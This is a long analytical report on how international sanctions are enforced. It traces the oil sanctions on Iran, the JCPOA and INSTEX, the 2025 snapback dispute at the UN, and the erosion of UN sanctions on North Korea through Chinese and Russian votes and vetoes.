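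The United States pressed Iran's other customers to buy less oil. A law that Obama signed on the last day of 2011 threatened sanctions against any foreign bank that did significant business with Iran's central bank, which collected the country's oil revenue. China, Japan, India and South Korea were together buying about 1.4 million barrels a day and were unlikely to stop all at once, so the law exempted the banks of any country that "significantly reduced" its purchases in each 180-day period.

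Congress did not define a significant reduction, but a group of senators suggested 18% of the amount paid. At a constant price, a country that bought 100,000 barrels a day would have to cut to 82,000 after six months, 67,000 after a year and 55,000 after eighteen months. By the end of 2012 the administration had exempted Japan, ten EU countries and nine other buyers, including China and India. These exemptions were a means of enforcement, because buyers had to keep reducing their purchases to retain them, although Wei discusses waivers as a possible sign that a government is unwilling to enforce its sanctions.

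From February 2013 an exempted buyer also had to hold its payments in an account in its own country, and Iran could spend the money only on that country's goods. This hurt Iran but helped exporters in India, South Korea and China, because Iran could not spend that money elsewhere. In effect, Iran was paying part of the compensation that the coalition against Iraq never managed to provide. India also arranged to pay for half its Iranian oil in rupees.

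The sanctions quickly cut Iran's oil exports from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012, and its oil revenue from $95 billion to $69 billion, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). The agency thought the insurance ban was especially effective because Asian importers relied on European insurers and had to suspend purchases temporarily. Exports averaged only 1.1 million barrels a day in the first nine months of 2013, the agency later reported.

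Agreement explains only part of the fall in Iran's oil exports. The EU had been buying about 600,000 barrels a day, roughly two-fifths of the total fall, and it stopped because its own governments decided to. The Asian buyers had no UN obligation to buy less oil, so their cuts owed more to American threats and the lack of insurance. China cut least, by about 25% (from 550,000 barrels a day in 2011 to an average of 410,000 in 2014–2016), while Japan, India and South Korea each cut by around 40%.

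### The 2015 bargain

An interim agreement that took effect in January 2014 let Iran's oil customers keep buying at their reduced level and gave Iran access to $700 million of its oil money each month. In July 2015 Iran concluded the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its uranium stockpile and on its centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their main nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

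The American relief consisted mostly of lifting secondary sanctions. American companies still could not trade with Iran, with a few exceptions such as airliners, and sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights remained. Iran still had no direct access to the American financial system. Treasury officials who had spent a decade warning banks away from Iran now encouraged them to return, but Iran complained that the ban on dollar payments kept European banks away. The Obama administration reportedly considered easing that ban in 2016 and decided against it.

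Oil exports recovered much better than banking. By May 2018 Iran was exporting about 2.45 million barrels a day, almost as much as in 2011. The EU was buying 520,000 barrels a day and India 620,000, nearly double what India bought in 2011.

### The American withdrawal

Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored the sanctions in two stages, in August and November. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, and every other party to the agreement opposed the withdrawal. When Trump added sanctions in 2019, he cited Iran's missile programme and its support for terrorism, neither of which the agreement restricted.

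So the United States broke the coalition it had built. It wanted more enforcement than its partners did, and European governments had not tired of the sanctions, so this was not enforcement fatigue. European governments thought the sanctions had achieved their purpose and that keeping Iran's nuclear programme limited now required trade with Iran. In terms of the participation condition, enforcing the new sanctions offered Europe no security benefit and perhaps made it less secure, so the expected penalty was the only remaining reason to comply.

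The withdrawal also doesn't fit Janeba's model well. The version in which the United States carries out secondary sanctions assumes that nothing could stop Iran from building a weapon, yet Iran was observing the limits when the sanctions returned. In the version where a threat works, Iran gives up the weapon because it expects to keep its trade in return, but after 2018 it had much less reason to expect that. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019 and said the renewed sanctions justified doing so.

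A defender of the withdrawal could reply that the agreement funded behaviour it did not restrict. If Iran spent its new oil income on armed groups, every year of compliance made that problem worse. This argument depends on Janeba's assumption that more trade leads to more such spending, which Janeba concedes may not hold. A government under sanctions might instead become more aggressive abroad to rally its people.

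### What Europe tried

In August 2018 the EU added the renewed American sanctions to its blocking statute, forbidding European companies to comply with them. Nearly all of the large ones complied anyway. Total gave up an investment of nearly $5 billion in Iran's South Pars gas field. Renault and Citroën suspended their plans to build cars in Iran, Siemens stopped seeking new business there, and the shipping lines Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd ended their services. SWIFT again disconnected the Iranian banks that were under American sanctions, this time without a request from the EU.

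According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Iran has produced and exported less crude oil since sanctions announcement* (2018), France had stopped importing Iranian crude by the end of June, before the statute took effect. Janeba reports that the EU never applied the statute's ban on complying with American sanctions and that no company went to court for compensation. The ban would have been hard to apply because a company could say it had left Iran for commercial reasons. Applying it would also have punished European firms that the sanctions had already hurt.

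European governments also tried to build a payment channel that American sanctions could not easily reach. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany registered the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a company meant to match imports with exports so that no money had to move between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German firm sells €500,000 of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, while an Iranian grower sells €500,000 of pistachios to a shop chain in France. The French buyer pays the German seller through INSTEX, and the hospital pays the grower through a partner company in Iran. Neither payment uses dollars or a bank transfer between Europe and Iran.

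This works only if trade in the two directions roughly balances. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, it sold Iran far more than it bought, so there were too few European importers to fund the payments to exporters. Governments could have filled the gap with their own euros but never worked out how, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. The junior diplomats who first ran the project knew little about trade with Iran, and officials in finance ministries and central banks often did not want to help weaken American sanctions.

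INSTEX completed its first transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood-treatment medicine, in March 2020, fourteen months after its creation. In *INSTEX successfully concludes first transaction*, the UK government promised that more would follow, but none did. By then Iran was exporting about 2 million fewer barrels of oil a day than in May 2018. At $60 a barrel, the transaction was worth about six minutes of those lost sales.

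INSTEX's ten shareholder governments voted to dissolve it in March 2023. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran for blocking every later proposal. A Bourse & Bazaar article puts most of the blame on Europe, though its writer had argued for such a company from the start and so has a stake in the idea. Iranian obstruction may well explain why there was no second transaction, but not why Europe limited INSTEX largely to humanitarian goods when Iran had been promised oil sales.

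### Oil exports before and after each step

The Trump administration exempted eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China, India, Japan and Turkey, then ended all the exemptions on 2 May 2019. Oil exports had already fallen to about 1.1 million barrels a day that April, according to International Energy Agency figures in Rudaw's *Iran oil exports cut by 1.7mn bpd since May 2018* (2019). The Iran Times (2021) gives an official American estimate of 400,000 barrels a day for 2020, which it notes is lower than most others.

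| Period | Situation | Exports (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---:|
| 2011 | Before the main oil sanctions | 2.5 |
| 2012 | EU embargo and American sanctions on the central bank | 1.5 |
| January–September 2013 | Buyers keep cutting to earn exemptions | 1.1 |
| 2014–2016 | Interim agreement | 1.06 |
| May 2018 | Sanctions lifted; the United States withdraws | 2.45 |
| September 2018 | First American sanctions restored | 1.9 |
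| April 2019 | Last full month of exemptions | 1.1 |
| 2020 | No exemptions; pandemic | 0.4 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because some of the figures include condensate, a very light oil, and others do not, and because tankers increasingly hid what they carried from 2018. The pandemic also cut demand for oil in 2020. *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*, from the American energy research foundation EPRINC, puts exports at 680,000 barrels a day in mid-2020. But on any of these estimates, the United States, acting against its partners' wishes, cut Iran's exports at least as far as the whole coalition had in 2012 and 2013.

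### Compliance without consent

This compliance is striking compared with the record in Iraq. France sent an aircraft to Baghdad in 2000 despite American objections, but in 2018 French companies left Iran because of American sanctions that France opposed and no UN resolution supported. India, which says it follows the Security Council's guidance on Iran, is not known to have bought any Iranian oil after its exemption ended.

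However, the threat of losing the American market drove away the buyers with the most business in the United States and left those with the least. China took 30% to 50% of Iran's oil exports before 2018 and 75% to 95% from 2023 to 2025, according to EPRINC. Total exports have since recovered to roughly 2 million barrels a day, carried largely by the shadow fleet. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Soaring Oil Exports* attributes the recovery up to 2023 to looser American enforcement as well as Chinese demand for cheap crude, so the threat may have weakened partly because the United States enforced it less.

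The threat had some effect even in China. In late 2018 the Bank of Kunlun, which had been cut off from American banks since 2012, reportedly stopped letting Iran convert its money into dollars and other hard currencies. The bank is part of the state oil company CNPC's group. CNPC had more to lose than the bank, and it also withdrew from South Pars.

The loss of goodwill is harder to measure. In 2020 the United States claimed to have restored the UN sanctions through snapback, although it had left the agreement, and almost all the other members of the Security Council rejected the claim. But European governments kept cooperating with the United States where they agreed with it. In January 2019, the same month that INSTEX was founded, the EU put part of Iran's intelligence service on its terrorism list over alleged plots in Europe.

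Critics also warned that secondary sanctions would drive other countries away from the dollar. So far, Iran's case offers only limited support for this. Ten European governments, all friendly to the United States, invested in a company meant to avoid American banks, which would have been hard to imagine in 2012. But they invested little, and the company failed. Bourse & Bazaar regards it as a missed chance to strengthen the euro in world trade. China's purchases of Iranian oil are better evidence that a large trade can survive American banking sanctions, but Iran's oil is too small a part of world commerce to show much about the dollar's overall position.

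The harder test would be a threat to a major Chinese bank. In August 2026, during a war with Iran, the United States threatened sanctions on countries that kept economic ties with Iran and penalised nearly 60 firms, people and ships, including a cooking-oil refinery in France. None of the Chinese financial institutions suspected of handling Iran's oil money was on the list, according to a Reuters report cited by Wang and Qi (2026) in *US unveils new sanction intended to strangle Iran's economy*, from the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Sanctions experts told Raufoglu, in *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, that the campaign could work only if the United States acted on its threats. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* expected Iran to survive unless China faced meaningful sanctions. A large Chinese bank has far more dollar business to lose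 than Kunlun did, so the threat might well succeed. If it failed, the United States would have to cut off a bank that many American companies use, and China would have a much stronger reason to build a payment system that doesn't use the dollar.

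## Iran: the return of UN sanctions and its rejection by Russia and China, 2025–2026

After 2018, American sanctions cut Iran's oil exports without help from the Security Council. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany went back to the Council to restore the UN sanctions it had lifted under the nuclear agreement. They used snapback, a procedure Russia and China had voted for when the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231, as recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

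### How snapback works

Under the snapback procedure, any party to the nuclear agreement could notify the Security Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days, without the usual vote to impose them, unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.

One permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, even if the other fourteen Council members wanted the relief to continue. This protected the sanctions against the kind of gradual loss of support that had happened over Iraq. Even if support in the Council declined for ten years, a single Western permanent member could still restore them.

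Security Council Report set out the steps on the eve of the first vote:

| Day | Rule | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A party notifies the Council | 28 August: Britain, France and Germany give notice |
| 10 | If no member has proposed continuing the relief, the Council's president must | 8 September: South Korea, as president, submits a draft |
| By day 30 | The Council votes | 19 September: the draft fails |
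| 30 | The old resolutions return unless the Council has voted to continue relief | Evening of 27 September in New York |

The three European governments gave notice in late August so that the process would end before two dates in October 2025. Russia would take over the Council's monthly presidency on 1 October, and the president schedules the votes. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, and the chance to use snapback would expire with it.

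### Thirty days in September

The European notice was based on Iran's enriched uranium. Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the agreed limit. It had enriched several hundred kilograms to 60% purity, when the agreed limit was 3.67% and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Nobody outside Iran could say where that material was, because Iran had shut out inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June.

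Britain, France and Germany offered to extend resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement in Cairo with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on how inspections might resume. The agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked whether Iran was carrying it out before the 30-day period for restoring UN sanctions ended. The three countries went ahead with restoring the sanctions.

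On 19 September four Security Council members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Guyana abstained, as did South Korea, which had submitted the draft only because the rules required it to. A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. Every member voted as before and the proposal failed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Sierra Leone and Slovenia objected that the text gave Iran more time without firm conditions.

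Each draft received four votes, five short of the nine required, so both failed without a veto. Snapback was designed to restore sanctions even if majority support for them had eroded. In this case the majority still held, and snapback served to bypass the Russian and Chinese veto. If the nine members had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

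Most members hold that the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 came back into force on 27 September, and that governments must again inspect suspect Iranian ships and aircraft.

### Whether the sanctions are law

Russia, China and Iran say that the European notice was void. In their view, resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended permanently. Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, goes through their reasons in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

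One of Russia and China's objections is procedural. They read resolution 2231 together with the nuclear agreement, which is annexed to it. Under the agreement, a party with a complaint had to take it to a joint commission and then to foreign ministers, with an advisory board giving a non-binding opinion, before going to the Security Council. This could take up to 35 days. The Europeans opened the procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it, and the commission never met on their complaint. They had also relied on the same rule when Iran began to exceed its limits in response to the American withdrawal, telling Iran that it first had to exhaust the dispute procedure.

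The other main objection is that the Europeans lost their standing by breaking the agreement first. Iran argues that they failed to deliver the trade it had been promised once the United States left, and that a party that abandons its obligations cannot keep its rights. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has treated such "clean hands" arguments with caution, and thinks this one would be better framed in terms of reciprocity and good faith.

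Britain replied that snapback requires only a notification from a party that believes there has been significant non-performance. Its ambassador quoted this rule to the Council before the September vote (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). France later added that the Council had voted and rejected continued sanctions relief, so members had to respect the result (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, transcript of a July 2026 meeting). The United States and Germany, which had signed the notice but had no seat on the Council, took the same position. The United States could not have given the notice itself, as its failed attempt in 2020 had shown.

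The argument about expiry depends on whether the notice was valid. If it was, the sanctions returned three weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire, and if it was void, they did not return at all. The European case for the notice looks stronger, because the rule in the resolution mentions only a notification, and snapback would be of little use if an unwilling party could block it by never convening a commission. But the Europeans could have answered the objection about missing steps by lodging a complaint by 27 July. The dispute procedure and the 30-day clock together take at most 65 days, so the process would still have finished before Russia's presidency.

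In practice, UN staff sided with the Europeans by putting the sanctions committee's website and list of names back online. Russia asked the secretary-general to take the announcement down, arguing that the staff must not choose between members who disagree.

*Snapback*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, calls Russia and China's refusal to accept the outcome of a Council vote unprecedented for a permanent member, as far as its writer could establish. The refusal went further than anything Russia did over Iraq. In the 2000 dispute over flights to Baghdad, Russia contested only what a rule allowed, whereas in Iran's case Russia and China deny that any rule or committee exists.

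### A committee that cannot decide

Snapback revived the 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, and the committee's panel of experts. The reversed veto, which had kept Russia and China from blocking the return of sanctions, did not extend to either body. A committee proposal passes only if no member objects within ten days, and all members must agree even on a meeting's agenda.

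The committee still did some work. By June 2026 it had let through all 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, despite the letters from China and Russia. The requests are a small sign that some countries were applying the sanctions, since a government that thought they no longer applied would have had no reason to ask. But the committee is supposed to report every 90 days and had not agreed on a single report. In April Russia and China apparently blocked an American request to update the sanctions list and turned down the eight people the UN had proposed for the panel, leaving it without experts, according to Security Council Report. The United States and its European allies answered that these objections only proved that the committee existed, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*.

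Council members then disagreed over whether the Council could discuss the committee at all. In March the United States, which held the presidency, scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. Russia and China refused to approve the month's programme, but the United States convened the meeting anyway. Russia forced a procedural vote on the agenda and lost. Much the same happened in June and July.

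| Date | Question before the Council | Votes on the pro-sanctions side | Votes on the other side | Abstaining |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue relief? | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend resolution 2231 by six months? | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold the meeting on the committee? | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold the meeting on the committee? | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| July 2026 | Hold the meeting on resolution 2231? | 11 | 2 | 2 |
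| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel? | 11 | 2 (both vetoes) | 2 |

The pro-sanctions side grew because the Council's membership changed. Five elected members left at the end of 2025, including Algeria, Guyana and South Korea, and all five successors voted with the Western governments. Among the members that stayed, Pakistan moved from supporting relief to abstaining, while Somalia moved from the pro-sanctions side to abstaining. These votes are not strictly comparable, since a government may be willing to let the Council discuss sanctions it does not intend to enforce. Still, they are evidence against the view that the coalition was weakening.

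### Every other committee

The dispute also left all the other sanctions committees without chairs. Elected members usually fill these posts, and the Council agrees on the whole list as a package. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how negotiations over the 2026 package broke down. The first obstacle was apparently the United States' objection to Colombia chairing the Haiti committee, at a time when the two countries' presidents were at odds. Colombia gave up the post in December 2025, which left the disagreement over the Iran committee. Russia and China rejected any list that included that committee, while the Western members insisted on including it.

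Colombia then proposed a compromise. Members would agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, the committee would meet once to appoint that person, and the Council would publish a list of all the other chairs without mentioning Iran. The Western members agreed to separate the Iran appointment from the others, which they had strongly opposed. Russia and China were apparently still unwilling, because the plan required the Iran committee to meet.

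This became the longest gap in these appointments since the Council began recording them in 1979. Each month's Council president took over the most urgent tasks, but some members did not want this arrangement to work too well because it might reduce the pressure to reach an agreement. Committees could not receive briefings from their own experts between published reports. A working group on children in armed conflict, whose work is unrelated to Iran, fell seven reports behind.

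Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating against the rest of the Council for restoring the sanctions. Remarks by Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, lend this view some support. Responding to a protest by the elected members in August, he also complained about the sanctions on North Korea, Sudan, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. If Forti is right, restoring the sanctions on Iran gave Russia and China a reason to obstruct work on other sanctions.

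### The September veto

The committee has no end date, but the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 10 September, a day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council, Nebenzya said that Russia would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances" (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). The United States still proposed a one-year extension of the panel, and Russia and China vetoed it a week later.

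The veto removed very little monitoring, because the panel had never had any members. The Council had already gone a year without a working panel (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Before the veto, the experts could have started work if Russia and China had dropped their opposition, but now the Council would also have to pass a new resolution.

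An American diplomat said the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep* (2026). The US government alleges, in an editorial by VOA, which speaks for one side of the dispute, that Russia has bought ballistic missiles from Iran and supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the restored resolutions. If these allegations are true, Russia had a motive for keeping investigators out that was unrelated to the interpretation of resolution 2231. Nebenzya said the draft had no legal basis and that Russia and China had urged the United States not to force a vote.

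After the vote, the American delegation said it would stop trying to set up the panel and concentrate on appointing a chair and updating the sanctions list, Anadolu Agency reported. Russia and China can block both steps too. A monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel after Russia's 2024 veto, was the more practical alternative, and by October the United States was pressing for a new body.

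Neither side had changed its position by the end of the year. After the Council met on 7 December 2026 to discuss the committee, Iran wrote to the Council's president that there was no legal basis for any further reports or meetings on its nuclear programme, according to ANI's *Iran rejects UNSC briefing on nuclear program* (2026).

### What an automatic rule could restore

Snapback led the EU to reinstate certain sanctions of its own, as RUSI notes, and any government that wants to seize an Iranian arms shipment or freeze a listed company's account can now cite a binding resolution. The economic effect is harder to detect, because American sanctions had already driven most large companies out of Iran. RUSI expected that Russia and China's rejection of the UN measures would make other countries feel free to ignore them, including countries that have long helped Iran to trade.

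The threat of snapback may have achieved more than snapback itself. In the 30 days before the sanctions returned, Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections. Once they returned, Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA, although Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, found the details unclear. The agreement might have failed anyway, but this sequence fits Bapat and Kwon's argument that a credible threat often works before anyone imposes sanctions.

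The restored resolutions also gave Britain and France a say in any settlement, because either could veto a resolution to lift the UN sanctions. The United States and Iran could end their war and agree on terms by themselves, but they could not lift those sanctions. France told the Council in July that it would consider lifting them only after a robust agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China would then have to decide whether to vote to end sanctions that they say ended in 2025.

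A changed view of the dispute, rather than enforcement fatigue, explains the Russian and Chinese position. Both had let the original six resolutions pass when either could have vetoed them, and the UN measures never stopped China from buying Iran's oil. Since then, China had come to blame the American withdrawal of 2018, which it said had left Iran with no choice but to scale back its compliance, and Russia had become Iran's ally. In terms of the participation condition, no voting procedure could change how much security the two governments gained from containing Iran. That benefit had shrunk for both, and for Russia containment may have become a disadvantage.

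The negotiators of 2015 could have protected the monitoring better by making the panel's mandate open-ended, like the committee's, and letting the secretary-general appoint the experts without the committee's consent. The experts would then have been reporting on Iran's arms trade from late 2025, even though Russia and China rejected the sanctions. Their reports could have embarrassed both governments and given others the evidence to act against particular ships and firms. But the experts would still have depended on governments to answer their letters, and Russian and Chinese officials would still have decided what crossed their borders.

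## North Korea: from unanimous sanctions to the end of UN monitoring, 2006–2026

China and Russia deny that the UN sanctions on Iran still exist, but neither has declared the sanctions on North Korea void. In September 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister called for revising the North Korea sanctions, which he described as open-ended and inhumane, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *МИД РФ* (2026). His call implies that Russia still considers them in force. By then Russia had been buying North Korean shells for three years, in breach of resolutions it had voted for.

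### Ten resolutions, 2006–2017

Between October 2006 and December 2017, the Security Council unanimously adopted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea. In the same period, North Korea carried out six nuclear tests and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles. These counts come from *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that investigates sanctions violations.

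| Date | Resolution | What prompted it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, weapons-related goods and luxuries |
| June 2009 | 1874 | Second nuclear test | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; panel of experts |
| January and March 2013 | 2087, 2094 | Satellite launch; third nuclear test | More listed names; limits on banking and cash transfers |
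| March 2016 | 2270 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; partial ban on coal and iron exports |
| November 2016 | 2321 | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports |
| June 2017 | 2356 | Missile tests | More listed names |
| August 2017 | 2371 | Intercontinental missile tests | Full bans on coal, iron and seafood exports |
| September 2017 | 2375 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports |
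| December 2017 | 2397 | Intercontinental missile test | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude at 4 million; workers abroad to go home within two years |

The Council revised its limits on North Korean coal twice, each time making them easier to enforce. Resolution 2270 let North Korea keep selling coal if the income was for its people's livelihood and had no link to weapons. Customs officers could not tell from a shipment what the income would pay for, and China's imports of North Korean coal rose in 2016. That November, the Council replaced this condition with an annual cap of 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million, whichever came first, so officers could at least count tonnes. Eight months later it banned the trade altogether.

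### Why China and Russia agreed

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland, and President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". China shares a border of about 1,400 kilometres with North Korea, and a war could have driven refugees into China and brought American troops closer to the border. China may therefore have seen sanctions as the safest way to restrain both sides.

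The United States had also begun to penalise Chinese companies. In June 2017 the Treasury moved to cut off the Bank of Dandong, a small bank near the North Korean border, from the American financial system, and larger Chinese banks could see that the same might happen to them.

China and Russia softened the resolutions before voting for them. In September 2017 the United States proposed a complete oil embargo and an asset freeze on Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader. The resolution the Council adopted a few days later contained neither. China supplied most of North Korea's oil, and cutting off that supply might have caused North Korea's collapse, which China feared. Russia gave up very little, because its recorded trade with North Korea was worth less than $100 million a year.

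How much each of these reasons mattered can only be inferred. But together they show that the agreement depended on the circumstances of 2017, several of which changed within months.

### What Chinese trade data show

The export bans depended mainly on China, which bought almost everything North Korea sold. According to Chinese customs figures, China's imports from North Korea fell from about $2.6 billion in 2016 to $1.7 billion in 2017 and $0.2 billion in 2018, a drop of more than 90% in two years. Chinese exports to North Korea fell by about a third in 2018, to $2.2 billion.

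For a time China enforced the sanctions seriously. Customs figures leave out smuggling, and some of the banned trade surely went unrecorded. The figures also can't be used to check the cap on crude oil, because China stopped publishing its crude deliveries to North Korea in 2014. However, South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4% in 2018, its worst year since the famine of the 1990s. A bad harvest contributed, but smuggling evidently did not make up for the lost exports.

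Doing so cost China little, because North Korea supplied less than 0.2% of Chinese imports even in 2016. Traders in the border provinces were hit much harder than the country as a whole, but the national cost was too small to explain why China changed course.

### Looser enforcement after the 2018 summits

Kim met China's leader, Xi Jinping, for the first time in March 2018 and met Trump that June. He also declared a halt to long-range missile tests. That November, a commission that advises the US Congress on China reported that North Korean workers were returning to jobs in north-east China and that tourism and flights between the two countries had picked up.

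The official import figures barely changed, but banned goods were leaving North Korea by other routes. The UN Panel of Experts, citing one government, reported that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth an estimated $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019. That was more than China officially paid for all North Korean goods that year. The Panel also found that North Korea exceeded the cap on refined oil every year from 2018, mostly through transfers between ships at sea. When the United States asked the sanctions committee in July 2018 to halt further deliveries, Russia and China held up the request.

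In February 2019, Trump and Kim met in Hanoi and failed to agree on how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for closing its main nuclear site. That December, six days before the deadline for sending North Korean workers home, China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have let the workers stay abroad, lifted the bans on seafood and textiles, and exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas. They revived the proposal in 2021 but never put either version to a vote. The United States could have vetoed either version, so the reverse veto that had kept the Iraq embargo in place also protected these sanctions.

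North Korea closed its border in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and its trade with China fell well below the 2018 level. Trade figures for the years of the closure are therefore useless for judging how well China was enforcing the sanctions.

### The vetoes of May 2022

Resolution 2397 had committed the Council to further restrict North Korea's oil imports if the country launched another intercontinental ballistic missile. After North Korea resumed those launches in 2022, the United States proposed cutting the caps on those imports by a quarter, to 3 million barrels of crude oil and 375,000 barrels of refined products.

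On 26 May thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in its *MOFA Spokesperson’s Commentary on Failure to Adopt Draft UN Security Council Resolution* (2022) that nobody had vetoed a resolution on North Korea before. The General Assembly had decided a month earlier to hold a debate after every veto, and this was the first veto to trigger a debate, as Security Council Report explained in *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday’s Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022).

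China and Russia had both voted for the commitment in 2017, but it could not take effect without a new resolution. Unlike under snapback, the United States and its allies had to win a vote to tighten sanctions, and either China or Russia could veto the resolution.

China's ambassador said the countries concerned should not put "one-sided emphasis" on sanctions and neglect the resolutions' call for dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt resolution on DPRK sanctions* (2022). The resolutions do call for talks, and North Korea had received no sanctions relief for pausing its tests. But it had expanded its arsenal during the pause, and the veto rewarded it for resuming long-range launches.

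The war in Ukraine does not fully explain the vote. Russia's relations with the West had collapsed after it invaded three months earlier, but China and Russia had been trying to ease the sanctions since 2019, and North Korea did not begin sending Russia munitions until September 2023.

### How the Panel ended

Russia voted to renew the Panel's annual mandate in March 2023, ten months after vetoing new sanctions, but vetoed the next renewal in March 2024.

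| Vote | Russia | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017: resolution 2397 | For | For | Adopted 15–0 |
| May 2022: lower oil caps | Veto | Veto | 13 in favour; failed |
| March 2023: renew the Panel | For | For | Adopted 15–0 |
| March 2024: renew the Panel | Veto | Abstained | 13 in favour; failed |

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that Western countries were trying to "strangle" North Korea and that the sanctions had proved irrelevant to its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press (2024). Russia had wanted the sanctions to be reviewed every year, and the United States had partly accommodated it. The draft linked the Panel's renewal to wider discussion of the sanctions and of dialogue with North Korea, according to the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations' *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal of the 1718 Committee*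 (2024). Members also postponed the vote by six days to keep negotiating.

Nebenzya's complaints would have applied equally well in March 2023, when Russia voted to renew the Panel's mandate. By the time Russia vetoed the renewal in 2024, however, North Korean munitions were arriving in Russia and the Panel had begun to investigate them. On the day of the veto, the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called it an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself, in the Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations' *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024). These countries are hardly neutral, but the timing supports their interpretation.

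The Panel kept working until its mandate ran out on 30 April. That month three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. They identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11.

### What Russia and North Korea exchanged

Russia was firing artillery shells faster than its factories could make them, and North Korea had large stocks in the same calibres. One MSMT government reports that North Korea sent more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods from September 2023, along with at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and part of the heavy artillery for three brigades. The first shipments went by rail, but Russia later needed so many shells that it switched to cargo ships.

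Estimates of the number of shells differ widely. The same government put it at up to 9 million rounds in 2024 alone. The Open Source Centre, a British research group that works from public data such as satellite images, first estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. In March 2026 it put the total since mid-2023 at 8 to 11 million, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The two sources may have counted different kinds of ammunition, but the government's figure for one year looks like an upper limit. Even the lowest estimate is millions of shells, all of which the UN arms embargo forbade Russia to buy.

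In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty that included a promise of mutual defence. North Korea sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Russia late that year, and some fought in the Kursk region. Both governments acknowledged the deployment in April 2025. A South Korean state institute put the total sent by December 2025 at 21,000.

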